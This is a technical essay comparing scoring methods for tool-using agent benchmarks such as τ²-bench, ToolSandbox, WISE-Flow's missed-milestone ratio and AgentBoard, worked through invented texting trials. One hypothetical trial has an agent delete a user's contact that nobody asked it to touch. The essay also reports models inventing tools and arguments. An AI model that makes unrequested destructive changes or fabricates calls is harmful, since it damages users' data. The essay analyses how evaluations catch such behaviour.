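- The communication check searches the agent's messages for required facts, also as in τ-bench.
- Status assertions test particular conditions in the final world state, such as whether the customer's phone has service.
- Natural-language assertions test the conversation against a description, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".
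- Action matching tests whether every call in the reference solution appears in the trajectory.

A task earns its reward only if all the checks it uses pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026), for example, requires both the right database state and the natural-language assertions for success. But most of the listed checks have little effect on the airline and retail scores. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, airline rewards depend on the final database and the required facts, while retail rewards depend on the database and, for some tasks, natural-language assertions. Action matching doesn't count towards the final reward in either domain. None of the retail assertions tests whether the agent verified the customer's identity in time or obtained a valid confirmation, so the gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledged in τ-bench remains.

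The telecom domain instead uses only status assertions. For example, if the customer has no service, the scorer checks whether the phone is connected at the end, but doesn't require every other record to match a target. Any final state that satisfies the assertions passes, which relaxes the single-outcome requirement. An agent that does nothing fails, because Barres and colleagues build each telecom task by introducing a fault, such as switching on airplane mode, and verify that the task stays unsolved until every step of the solution has been applied.

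However, an assertion tests only what its author thought of. If the texting task's only assertion were that the right message is in the database, trial E would pass despite the deleted contact. Exact comparison is stricter about side effects, while status assertions are more tolerant of alternative solutions. Exact comparison therefore seems better suited to a shop or an airline, where an unrequested change could cost a customer money. There are many acceptable ways to fix a phone connection, and perhaps fewer expensive side effects, so status assertions seem to suit that task better.

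Designers can also keep the database comparison and add another check only where needed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows such as insurance claims and hotel bookings. Its scorer reports which fields differ from the correct database, so a developer can tell a duplicate support ticket from an ineligible refund. In 30 cases, it also applies a yes-or-no test to the agent's final response, for requirements that can't be checked from the database.

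### Keeping the final state and nothing else

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) dropped the extra checks in *A Matter of TASTE*. TASTE is a method for automatically generating harder tasks for τ²-bench's three domains. They acknowledge that a single check on the end state ignores efficiency and interaction quality, but they use it because it is simple and makes their scores comparable with published τ-bench results, which normally use the same check.

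The choice also suits how TASTE makes tasks. TASTE starts from a plausible sequence of tool calls and has a language model invent a customer and database records to fit, whereas a human author usually writes the scenario first and then works out the correct tool calls. Running the sequence produces the correct final database for every task. Later steps make the task harder by making the customer less cooperative or adding misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.72 and 0.94 on the corrected τ²-bench tasks and between 0.34 and 0.61 on the new ones.

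Automation makes tasks much cheaper to write, at about $2.50 each plus roughly $10 per domain. Before accepting a task, Keren and colleagues have a test agent try to solve it with scrambled, incomplete hints from the answer key. If the agent succeeds, the target outcome is reachable, but another outcome could be equally acceptable. The researchers also read all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and attributed every failure to the agents, which is reassuring about the hardest tasks. On the other tasks, an agent that found an unexpected but legitimate solution would still score 0.

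### Replacing the database with a model's account of it

Final-state comparison requires working databases and tools, which can take a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this work at PayPal by having language models imitate the whole system.

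A designer writes a scenario that contains the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting state of the accounts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One model simulates the customer and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, a state tracker reads the trajectory so far and records the proxy state, which is what the database would contain if it existed. For example, if the agent asks to add $200 to a balance and the simulated tool reports success, the tracker raises the balance by $200. At the end, a judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent met the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

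The agent can still take any path to the expected state, which is the main advantage of τ-bench's rule. A judge can also accept trivial differences in wording, so it might pass trial D. But models now produce both the record of what happened and the verdict, which is no longer a mechanical comparison, and they can be wrong about either.

Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between the judge and human experts, but their appendix gives a lower figure for goal completion, which determines the score. The judge and both experts agreed on goal completion in 82.7% of a sample of 50 conversations. Agreement was 94.7% both on whether the simulated tools had invented information and on whether the simulated user had. The three figures average just over 90%, which may be where the reported figure comes from. In a separate check of 50 state updates, human annotators found 92% of the tracker's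 entries correct.

The scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, the success rates of all five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-5's falling from 85.8% to 75.8%. The agents' ranking stayed the same, both in this experiment and in another where Gemini also ran the simulation. Proxy states therefore look good enough for choosing between agents whose abilities differ clearly, or for testing an agent before its tools exist, but they are a poor basis for claiming that an agent completes 85% of its tasks.

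Im's finding that judges miss forbidden changes doesn't directly apply to this method, because Im's judges were given no answer key, while PayPal's judge is given the expected final state. An unauthorized cancellation should be easier to notice as a difference between two states than as one line in a polite conversation. That works only if the tracker recorded the cancellation and the scenario's author wrote down what should have stayed the same. A real database records both automatically, including the contact that nobody thought to mention.

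## Similarity scores that give partial credit

An exact database comparison gives both trials C and D a score of 0, although the agent in D sent Dana a usable message and the agent in C sent nothing. ToolSandbox's similarity score distinguishes them because an agent earns part of the score for each milestone it reaches or nearly reaches.

ToolSandbox's scorer searches the whole trial for the milestones, although the name "final-state similarity" may suggest that it only compares the final databases with the correct ones. Some milestones concern tool calls or messages to the user, which may leave no trace in the final databases. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) comes close to describing the score as a comparison of final databases when it groups ToolSandbox with benchmarks whose scoring is "typically tied to final database hashes", among other checks. A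 hash is a short code computed from data, which lets a program check quickly whether two databases are identical.

### Finding the milestones in a trial

ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. The task designer specifies the milestones and which must come before others. This forms a directed acyclic graph, in which one-way arrows connect the milestones and never make a loop. In the texting task, arrows run from milestone 1 (service on) and milestone 2 (contact search) to milestone 3 (send call), and from milestone 3 to milestone 4 (message stored).

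The scorer then works in four steps:

1. It compares every milestone with every snapshot and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1.
2. It considers all the ways of matching milestones to snapshots that respect the arrows.
3. It keeps the matching with the highest average similarity. That average is the milestone score.
4. It does the same for the minefields. If their score is above zero, the trial's final score is 0.

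Trial B shows why the search for the best matching matters. In the table, the failed attempt to send counts as a call that matches milestone 3.

| What has just happened in trial B | Service on | Contact search | Send call | Message stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a message to Dana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent looks up Dana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent tries to send, gets an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
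| Agent turns service on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent sends again | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tells the user it is done | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first send call comes too early, because milestone 3 has to follow milestone 1. The scorer can use the second call instead, so all four milestones match perfectly and B scores 1 despite the failed attempt.

Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately, by counting turns. In their 2024 tests, Claude-3-Opus averaged 11.6 turns per task and GPT-4o averaged 12.2. They warn against judging agents by turn count alone, because an agent can finish early by being confidently wrong. Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models they tested, averaged 11.8 turns.

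### Scoring one milestone

A milestone about a database specifies what certain columns should contain, and the designer chooses how to compare each one. The cellular setting must match exactly, so its similarity is 1 or 0. For the text of a message, Lu and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the expected and actual messages, even with other words in between, and calculates how much of each message that series covers.

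The scorer combines the columns of a record with a geometric mean. If a record has p columns with similarities c₁ to cₚ, the record's similarity is:

d = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₚ)^(1/p)

If a milestone involves several records, the scorer pairs the expected records with the actual ones in whichever way gives the highest score, and again takes the geometric mean.

A geometric mean is zero whenever any of the scores it combines is zero. If the agent sends the right text to the wrong number, the message scores 1 for its text and 0 for its recipient. An ordinary average would give it 0.5, but the geometric mean gives it 0. That seems right, because the message is no use to Dana if someone else receives it.

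An error in one column lowers the score less when the record has more columns. If the wording scores 0.6 and everything else is correct, a message with two columns scores 0.775, and a reminder with four columns (text, time, latitude and longitude) scores 0.880.

### From milestones to a final score

Across milestones, the scorer uses an ordinary average. With m milestones v₁ to vₘ, and s(i) as the snapshot matched to milestone i, the milestone score is:

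score₊ = the highest possible value of [sim(v₁, s(1)) + … + sim(vₘ, s(m))] / m

The search covers only matchings in a permitted order. The final score is then:

score = score₊ if the minefield score is 0, and 0 otherwise

So a zero cancels everything else within a milestone, but a missed milestone costs only its share of the total.

Trial D needs a figure for its wording. ROUGE-L would give "Running late, back by seven" 0.8, because four of the five words match in order. That is generous, as it would also give 0.8 to "Running late, home by eight", which could leave Dana waiting for an hour. Suppose the designer picks a stricter measure that gives D's wording 0.6. The phone number is correct, so the stored message scores √(1 × 0.6), or about 0.775. If the scorer compares the arguments of the send call in the same way, milestone 3 also scores 0.775, and D's final score is:

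(1 + 1 + 0.775 + 0.775) / 4 ≈ 0.887

| Trial | Service on | Contact search | Send call | Message stored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.887 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is about 0.88, while the success rate for the same five trials is 40%. The mean doesn't show that the agent completed 88% of requests, because Trial C adds 0.5 to the total even though the user's message was never sent.

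These scores also depend on how the designer divides up the task. Lu and colleagues include the send call in their description of the texting task, but their count of milestones for each tool has none for the send tool. They explain that they mostly track changes through the databases instead. The task in the benchmark therefore probably has three milestones, not four. This and other reasonable choices would change C and D as follows:

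| Design of the answer key | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Four milestones, wording scores 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.887 |
| Four milestones, ROUGE-L for wording | 0.5 | 0.947 |
| Four milestones, send call must match exactly | 0.5 | 0.694 |
| Three milestones (no send call), wording scores 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.925 |

D's score varies by about 0.25 without any change in what the agent did. Differences between agents on the same tasks are more informative than the absolute scores, because every agent is scored against the same answer keys.

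### Damage and reversals

Trial E scores 1 despite the deleted contact because none of the four milestones checks the contact list after the search. An exact database comparison would detect the deletion without the designer having to anticipate it.

One way to do this is to make any call to the contact deletion tool a minefield, which would reduce E's score to 0. Another is a guardrail check, which tests whether a particular database changed between two milestones. But the agent in E deletes the contact after sending the message, which is the last milestone, so a guardrail between the first and last milestones would miss the deletion. The designer would have to add a later milestone, such as the agent's final reply, and extend the guardrail to it.

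The risk of damage like this also depends on which tools the agent has. ToolSandbox runs tasks with only the tools they need, and also with 3, 10 or all of the remaining tools added as distractions. With only the necessary tools, the agent in the texting task probably couldn't delete a contact.

The matching rule also lets an agent earn credit for work it later undoes. Suppose a user asks the agent to turn on Wi-Fi, and the agent turns it on and then off again before replying. If the only milestone is that the Wi-Fi setting is on, a snapshot from the middle of the trial matches it perfectly, so the trial scores 1 even though the Wi-Fi ends up off. Final-state comparison would fail this trial. A designer can prevent this in ToolSandbox by also requiring the setting to be on at a later milestone.

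### Minefields and doing nothing

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in 224 "insufficient information" tasks. In these tasks, they withhold a tool the agent needs, and the agent should notice that it cannot complete the task and tell the user. The minefields are calls that the agent could make only by inventing something.

Hitting a minefield resets the score to zero, so an agent that reached every milestone before the violation scores the same as one that achieved nothing. This is reasonable if the violation is an invented fact that makes the answer worthless, but the score can't show whether one agent's violation was worse than another's.

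It can also give high scores to agents that do very little. In 2024, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these tasks (ToolSandbox multiplies scores by 100), while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mistral-7B often failed to recognize that it should call a tool, and sometimes wrote code for the user instead. An agent that calls no tools can't hit a minefield that consists of a tool call. Gorilla, a model that could not read the output of its own tool calls, scored 69.2. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores "a side effect instead of a positive outcome".

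These tasks make up more than a fifth of the benchmark, so they also affect the overall averages. The last column below is calculated from the category averages and task counts that Lu and colleagues published.

| Model (2024) | All 1,032 tasks | 224 impossible tasks | Other 808 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 42.0 | 81.5 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 69.2 | 57.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.6 | 22.3 | 77.6 |
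| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 60.4 | 76.2 | 56.0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 54.9 | 39.4 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 76.8 | 16.8 |
| Command R+ | 24.7 | 35.3 | 21.8 |

Mistral-7B earned more than half of its total score on tasks where doing nothing is enough. If those tasks were removed, Mistral-7B would fall behind Command R+, GPT-3.5-Turbo would overtake Claude-3-Opus, and Claude-3-Haiku would overtake Gemini-1.5-Pro.

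But dropping the impossible tasks from the average would also hide GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendency to invent tools and arguments, which is reflected in its score of 22.3 on those tasks and could do a lot of harm on someone's phone. A high score on impossible tasks means much more when the agent can also do the possible ones, so the two averages are most useful side by side. Claude-3-Opus did fairly well on both kinds of task, so its 57.3 on the impossible ones is better evidence of restraint than Mistral-7B's 76.8.

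Minefields cover only the calls the designer listed. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, found runs where an agent called an irrelevant tool on an impossible task and was still scored as successful, because that call was not listed as a minefield. Such a call seems harmless if it only reads data.

### Why designers score the path

One reason is that agents can complete a task in many valid ways, and the search for the best matching ignores detours. This works well for trial B, but a valid path can still lose points. If the agent finds Dana's number in an old text message instead of searching the contacts, Dana gets the right message, but the agent misses milestone 2 and scores 0.75.

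Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each domain, such as contacts or reminders, a single search tool that covers every searchable field, so there is usually only one way to look something up. A benchmark with hundreds of overlapping tools would give agents many more ways to bypass a milestone.

Milestones are also useful because many requests to a phone assistant change nothing in the databases. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a ToolSandbox task in which the user asks for the temperature at their current location. A comparison of final databases would give the same result whether the agent looked up the temperature or made it up. The task's milestones include a weather lookup for that location and a reply to the user. A milestone can also use the output of an earlier tool call, so a designer could require the weather lookup to contain the coordinates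 that the location tool returned.

The third reason is diagnosis. Lu and colleagues describe a trial in which GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing the task. A success rate would record only a failure. The milestones showed that the agent had dealt with the phone settings blocking it and requested the current location, but had used most of its turns on the settings. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model needed to solve such problems in fewer turns. A developer would probably fix this problem differently from a failure to notice the settings at all.

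ToolSandbox's other well-known diagnosis depends less on partial credit. On tasks that depend on phone settings, GPT-4 scored 69.2, while the smaller GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 82.6. In the trajectories, GPT-4 often made dependent calls simultaneously, such as turning on Wi-Fi and searching for a holiday online. ToolSandbox always simulates the worst outcome in such cases, so the search runs before the Wi-Fi is on. A plain success rate for each category might have exposed the same weakness, and researchers still had to read the trajectories to explain it.

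The main drawback is the work of writing the answer keys. Two experts in conversational systems created ToolSandbox's tasks. One started with simple requests that need a single tool call, then made harder versions by leaving out information, switching off a setting or withholding a tool. Rewording a request produced another task that could reuse the same milestones. The second expert played the agent to check that each task was possible and that the milestones made sense. The researchers then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models.

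Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and "many iterations", which makes the benchmark hard to expand. Intermediate milestones are the hardest to write, because the designer has to decide whether a good agent could skip them. Lu and colleagues limited the number of tools partly to keep this work manageable, and they suggest that automatic methods for finding milestones could help. The designer of a τ-bench task only has to establish the right outcome.

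### Turning similarity into a pass or fail

Partial credit can be hard to interpret, because agents can get half of a task right and still give the user a useless result. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how many days are left until Christmas. The agent looks up the current date, which is in September 2026, but searches for Christmas 2024 and tells the user there are 622 days to go. The correct answer is 108. That task scored 0.500, as did another in which the agent saved a reminder with the text "Reminder" instead of asking the user what the reminder should say.

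A researcher who wants a success rate therefore needs a rule for which scores count as successes. Hwang and colleagues count any score above 0.55. They attribute this rule to Li, Huang and colleagues' *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (2025). Li, Huang and colleagues report ToolSandbox tasks as completed or incomplete but don't state a cut-off.

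With a passing threshold of 0.55, both examples that score 0.500 fail, as they should. But if every milestone scores either 1 or 0, an agent can miss one of three or four milestones, or two of five, and still pass. If there are only two, it must reach both. The share of the work an agent must complete therefore depends on how many milestones the designer wrote.

The choice of rule can change the success rate for the five texting trials from 40% to 100%:

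| Rule for success | Trials that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final databases identical to the key | A, B | 40% |
| Similarity of exactly 1 | A, B, E | 60% |
| Similarity above 0.55 | A, B, D, E | 80% |
| Similarity above 0.55, no milestone for the send call | A, B, C, D, E | 100% |

The last row is the most worrying. With three milestones, C scores 0.667 and passes, although the agent never sent the message. A higher cut-off would make C fail, but no cut-off can separate E from A and B, because all three score 1.

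A lenient threshold correctly passes the agent that scores 0.75 because it found Dana's number in an old message. But it also passes an agent that scores 0.75 because it missed the one milestone the user cares about. The average gives every milestone the same weight, so a threshold can't distinguish an unexpected shortcut from a failure at the last step. Counting each milestone as reached or missed has the same limitation.

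Thresholds can also make a table of results harder to read. Hwang and colleagues report 0.420 for the small model Qwen3.5-2B on ToolSandbox. This must be an average similarity, though it looks like a success rate of 42%. The model solved only 40.1% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, and its success rate can't be higher than that.

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that depends less on the number of milestones. A trial gets full marks whenever the agent reaches the complete goal state without hitting a minefield. The paper also drops the checks on how the agent words its final acknowledgement. Dropping these checks suits the models it tests, which choose each action from a menu instead of writing text. It may suit other agents too, since Hwang and colleagues found ten failures in one experiment that lost points only on the final reply. Under this rule, C fails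 with either three or four milestones because the message is missing. E still passes unless the designer has protected the contact list.

Researchers can also avoid the conversion by publishing both numbers. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a test of whether extra tools distract agents on 32 ToolSandbox scenarios. When agents had all the tools instead of a limited selection, the rate of full success was 2.9 percentage points lower and similarity was 0.2 lower. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so this experiment can't show that the two measures disagree. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, because the scorer calculates them from the same trials, and it lets readers see whether an improved agent finishes more tasks or only gets further in the ones it fails.

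## The missed-milestone ratio

The missed-milestone ratio (MMR) counts the steps an agent missed, not the tasks it failed, so it also reflects progress on unfinished tasks. Zhou and colleagues used it in January 2026 to test their workflow method, WISE-Flow. For each task, they divide the number of milestones the agent missed by the number the task requires, and then average over tasks:

MMR = (missed₁/m₁ + missed₂/m₂ + … + missed_N/m_N) / N

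Here N is the number of tasks, mᵢ is the number of milestones that task i requires, and missedᵢ is the number of those the agent didn't reach. A lower ratio is better. If the agent attempts each task several times, the average covers all the trials.

MMR weights every task equally, however many milestones it has. Suppose an agent misses one of two milestones in a short task and one of ten in a long task. Its MMR is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%, although it missed 2 of the 12 milestones, or 17%.

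*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, averages the share of required subgoals completed in each episode, rather than the share missed. If a new instruction interrupts a job, the answer key splits that job into two subgoals, one before the interruption and one after it. In an episode with one other subgoal, the interrupted job then makes up two of three subgoals instead of one of two, so it has more weight in the score even though the work is the same.

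### Missed milestones and similarity

ToolSandbox's similarity score is the average match across a task's milestones. If every match is exactly 0 or 1 and the agent hits no minefield, the score is the share of milestones reached:

similarity = (m − missed) / m = 1 − missed/m

Averaged over tasks, MMR is then 1 minus the mean similarity, and reporting both adds nothing.

Hitting a minefield reduces similarity to 0 but doesn't affect MMR, which has no term for minefields. An agent that reaches every milestone but also makes a forbidden call therefore gets the worst possible similarity (0) and the best possible MMR (0%).

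They also differ when a match is partial. MMR needs a cut-off for counting a milestone as reached, and Zhou and colleagues don't state one. In trial D, the altered wording gives the send call and the stored message a match of 0.775 each, so both count as reached under a lenient cut-off and as missed under a strict one.

| Trial | Share missed, lenient cut-off | Share missed, strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
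| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 10% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues appear to have used a lenient cut-off for counting a milestone as reached. In all 12 of their ToolSandbox results, the share of milestones reached is higher than the milestone similarity, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, WISE-Flow reached 97.5% of milestones but had a similarity of 0.910. If only perfect matches counted as reached, the share could not exceed the similarity, because partial matches would raise only the similarity. Minefields could also cause such a gap, but they are mostly in ToolSandbox's impossible tasks, and Zhou and colleagues say their 76 tasks come from other categories. So 10% is probably the better estimate for the five texting trials.

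*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents that gather and organize information from the web, avoids this ambiguity by defining several scores. Each task has checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several evaluation steps. One score is the fraction of checkpoints where every step is correct. Another, looser score is the average fraction of correct steps per checkpoint. If a task has two checkpoints with four steps each, an agent that gets all four steps right in one and three in the other scores 0.5 on the stricter score and 0.875 on the looser one.

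### Milestones on τ²-bench

Zhou and colleagues also report MMR for τ²-bench's telecom tasks, but don't explain what they count as a milestone there. Barres and colleagues give each task a list of solution calls, which fix the faults, and a set of assertions, which test the final state. Either the calls or the assertions could serve as milestones.

The choice of milestones could change the ratio substantially. Suppose a customer has no mobile data because airplane mode is on and roaming is off, and the agent fixes only airplane mode. If the milestones are the two solution calls, the agent missed 50% of them. If the only milestone is an assertion that mobile data works, the agent missed 100%.

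With no added guidance, an agent running on the model Qwen3-235B solved 39.5% of trials and missed 43.8% of milestones. If each task's only milestone were a single assertion, the agent would have missed 60.5% of them, the share of trials it failed. At least some tasks must therefore have finer milestones, which could be solution calls or several assertions per task.

### Progress that may not help the customer

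MMR can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. On the telecom tasks, the Qwen3 agent solved 39.5% of trials both with and without WISE-Flow's guidance, but guidance reduced its MMR from 43.8% to 36.7%. If successful trials missed no milestones, the agent missed about 72% of milestones in its failed trials without guidance and about 61% with it. The guided agent may therefore be closer to solving more tasks.

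A telecom task stays unsolved until every solution call has run, so an agent that makes three of four repairs usually leaves the customer with a phone that still doesn't work.

Like the similarity score, MMR gives every milestone the same weight, so an agent that sent the message but missed two preparatory milestones would get the same 50% as trial C. It also doesn't count harmful extra actions, so trial E gets a perfect 0%, and it penalizes valid shortcuts, such as finding Dana's number in an old text message.

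A measure of an agent's progress can miss an improvement in its success rate. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports a related measure on τ²-bench, an "action reward" based on how many of the expected actions an agent carries out. Training raised a Qwen2.5-14B agent's success rate on the airline tasks from 16% to 28%, but its action reward was 75 before and after. One possible reason is that the trained agent made fewer unwanted changes, which a count of expected actions doesn't measure.

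### Adding errors to the score

Zhou and colleagues argue that steady progress without failures matters as much to customers as the final outcome. They therefore combine milestones with errors in a score called Fβ ("F-beta"), adapted from a measure used to evaluate text-understanding systems in 1992. For each task they calculate:

- recall, R = (m − missed) / m, the share of milestones reached
- precision, P = (actions − errors) / actions, the share of actions without an error

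They then combine the two:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. Zhou and colleagues choose β = 5 because they consider a missed milestone more harmful than an occasional error. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P × R shows how strong that preference is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) / (β²/R + 1/P)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. At β = 5, recall has 25/26 of the weight and precision has 1/26. The table compares this with β = 1, which weights them equally.

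| Milestones reached | Actions that fail | Fβ at β = 5 | Fβ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | One in ten | 0.996 | 0.947 |
| All | Half | 0.963 | 0.667 |
| All | Three in four | 0.897 | 0.400 |
| Nine in ten | None | 0.903 | 0.947 |
| Half | None | 0.510 | 0.667 |

At β = 5, an agent that reaches every milestone scores 0.963 even though half of its actions fail, which is higher than the 0.903 for an agent that makes no errors but misses one milestone in ten.

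Fβ therefore barely changes the scores of the texting trials. Trial B reaches every milestone, but one of its four tool calls fails, so P is 0.75 and Fβ is 0.987. Zhou and colleagues don't define an action error precisely. If it means a failed tool call, trial E scores 1 because the deletion worked, and even if the deletion counted as an error, E would score 0.987. The mean over the five trials is about 0.90 with the lenient cut-off for D and 0.80 with the strict one, the same values as 1 − MMR.

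The same thing happens in the published results. Fβ is within 0.8 percentage points of 1 − MMR in all 12 τ²-bench results. For WISE-Flow with Qwen3, the two figures are 0.6343 and 0.6335. On ToolSandbox, they differ by at most 0.4 points. The standard deviations also nearly match, at 0.1216 and 0.1217 for WISE-Flow with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ²-bench.

Comparing one-pass and three-pass workflows is a sharper test, because one-shot success rose by 20 points. Fβ rose by 1.8 points and 1 − MMR by 1.7, so including errors added only about a tenth of a point to the increase.

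Zhou and colleagues call Fβ "more holistic and discriminative" than any single metric. Their own results don't support this at β = 5, because Fβ is then almost the same metric as MMR. Giving missed milestones more weight than errors is reasonable, but 25 times the weight seems far too much. At β = 2, precision would have a fifth of the total weight, and an agent that reached every milestone with half of its actions failing would score 0.833. Reporting precision separately would be simpler and would let readers decide how much an error matters, which depends on whether the failed action was a contact search or a card payment.

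### Progress rate in AgentBoard

Before WISE-Flow, *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a progress rate to measure agents' partial progress in nine kinds of text-based task, including household chores, games, web shopping and spreadsheets. Many models at the time solved almost none of these tasks, so success rates couldn't show which of them were better.

For most tasks, people divided the goal into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For other tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, a program measures how closely the current state matches the goal. In both cases the progress rate is the highest score reached so far, so an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes its work.

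Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals, though agents could still take detours between subgoals. They also wrote new subgoals for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, because the existing ones were sparse and unevenly weighted. Editing the problems makes the scores fairer but removes some of the freedom an agent would have in real use.

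To test the metric, four of the paper's authors rated 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was above 0.95 on every task. The raters couldn't see the automatic scores, but they had helped to develop the metric. The result is good evidence that the metric measures what its designers meant by progress, but weaker evidence that users would agree with that definition.

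Ma and colleagues conclude that progress rate distinguishes models better than success rate. This seems right for weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b solved 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. On the web shopping tasks, however, success rate distinguished GPT-4 from Lemur-70b better. GPT-4 solved 39.0% of tasks and Lemur-70b only 11.6%, although their progress rates were similar, at 76.5% and 71.8%.

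Progress rate also gives credit to agents that never finish. CodeLlama-34b often failed to give the "finish" command in tasks that used tools. It had a higher overall progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage of progress rate, because an error at the end doesn't hide the model's ability at earlier steps. That makes sense for someone developing a model, but someone choosing an agent would probably prefer the one that finishes.

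### Grading notes and turn counts

ToolSandbox's scorer needs access to the databases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses grading notes, which are short written statements of what the agent should do, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language model checks the trajectory against each note several times, and the majority verdict determines whether the agent satisfied it. An agent's progress on a task is the share of notes it satisfied.

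The judge's instructions would handle the texting trials fairly well. The judge must fail any note that requires a tool the agent never called, whatever the agent told the user, so C wouldn't get credit for sending the message. It must also ignore differences in style and grammar, so D might pass. But the judge sees only the trajectory, so it would miss the failure if the send tool reported success without storing a message, as Chong and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out ToolSandbox's minefields.

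GPT-4.1 turned ToolSandbox's milestones into notes, which were then reviewed by hand. Some milestones became several notes. In one task, the agent has to find the user's current city while low battery mode is on. One note requires it to enable Wi-Fi, and another requires it to do so after turning off low battery mode. Two more notes require the same for location services. An agent that fixes all the settings but never looks up the location satisfies five of the seven notes, or 71%. Without the two notes about order, it would satisfy three of five, or 60%.

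Chong and colleagues also measure how quickly an agent makes progress. One metric is the area under the curve (AUC) of progress against conversational turns, which is higher if the agent satisfies notes early. The other is progress per turn, the final progress divided by the number of turns needed to reach it. The simulated user is either an expert, who gives clear and complete answers, or a non-expert, who is vague and leaves things out.

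The table shows results on easy τ²-bench airline tasks, with 20 trials per task. "Best" means the highest value in each task's 20 trials, averaged over tasks.

| Agent | Simulated user | Mean progress | Best progress | Best AUC | Best progress per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Expert | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-expert | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Expert | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
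| GPT-4o-mini | Non-expert | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Large | Expert | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Large | Non-expert | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Best progress is the same for both users, but the turn-based metrics fall sharply with the non-expert. This is mostly to be expected from the setup, since an agent needs more turns when the user holds back information. The figures are still useful for estimating how much longer it takes to help a vague customer.

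The best of 20 trials is a generous measure because a customer usually gets only one, so the mean is a better guide to what a customer can expect. Mistral-Large has a perfect best-progress score with the expert user, but its mean is 0.65, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.70.

AUC can also reward early activity that hasn't helped the user yet. In one ToolSandbox task, a non-expert user wants to hear an upcoming reminder. Mistral-Nemo searched immediately, told the user it had found nothing for today or tomorrow, and found the reminder only after the user suggested looking further ahead. GPT-5 first asked about the user's time zone and which reminder they wanted. Both took the same number of turns and made the same progress per turn (0.20), but Mistral-Nemo's AUC was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Three of the task's four notes concern tool calls, so Mistral-Nemo could earn most of the credit before the user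 had learned anything.

Chong and colleagues report that their framework ranks some agents differently from the original benchmarks, and they attribute this to the user's influence. Under τ²-bench's own scoring, GPT-4o-mini solved every easy airline task at least once in 20 trials, while Mistral-Nemo solved 80% of them. With grading notes and a simulated expert user, Mistral-Nemo solved every task and GPT-4o-mini solved 80%. But both the simulated user and the scoring method changed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. The scores also move in steps of 20 points, which suggests that there were only five easy tasks and that the two agents differed by one task in each comparison.

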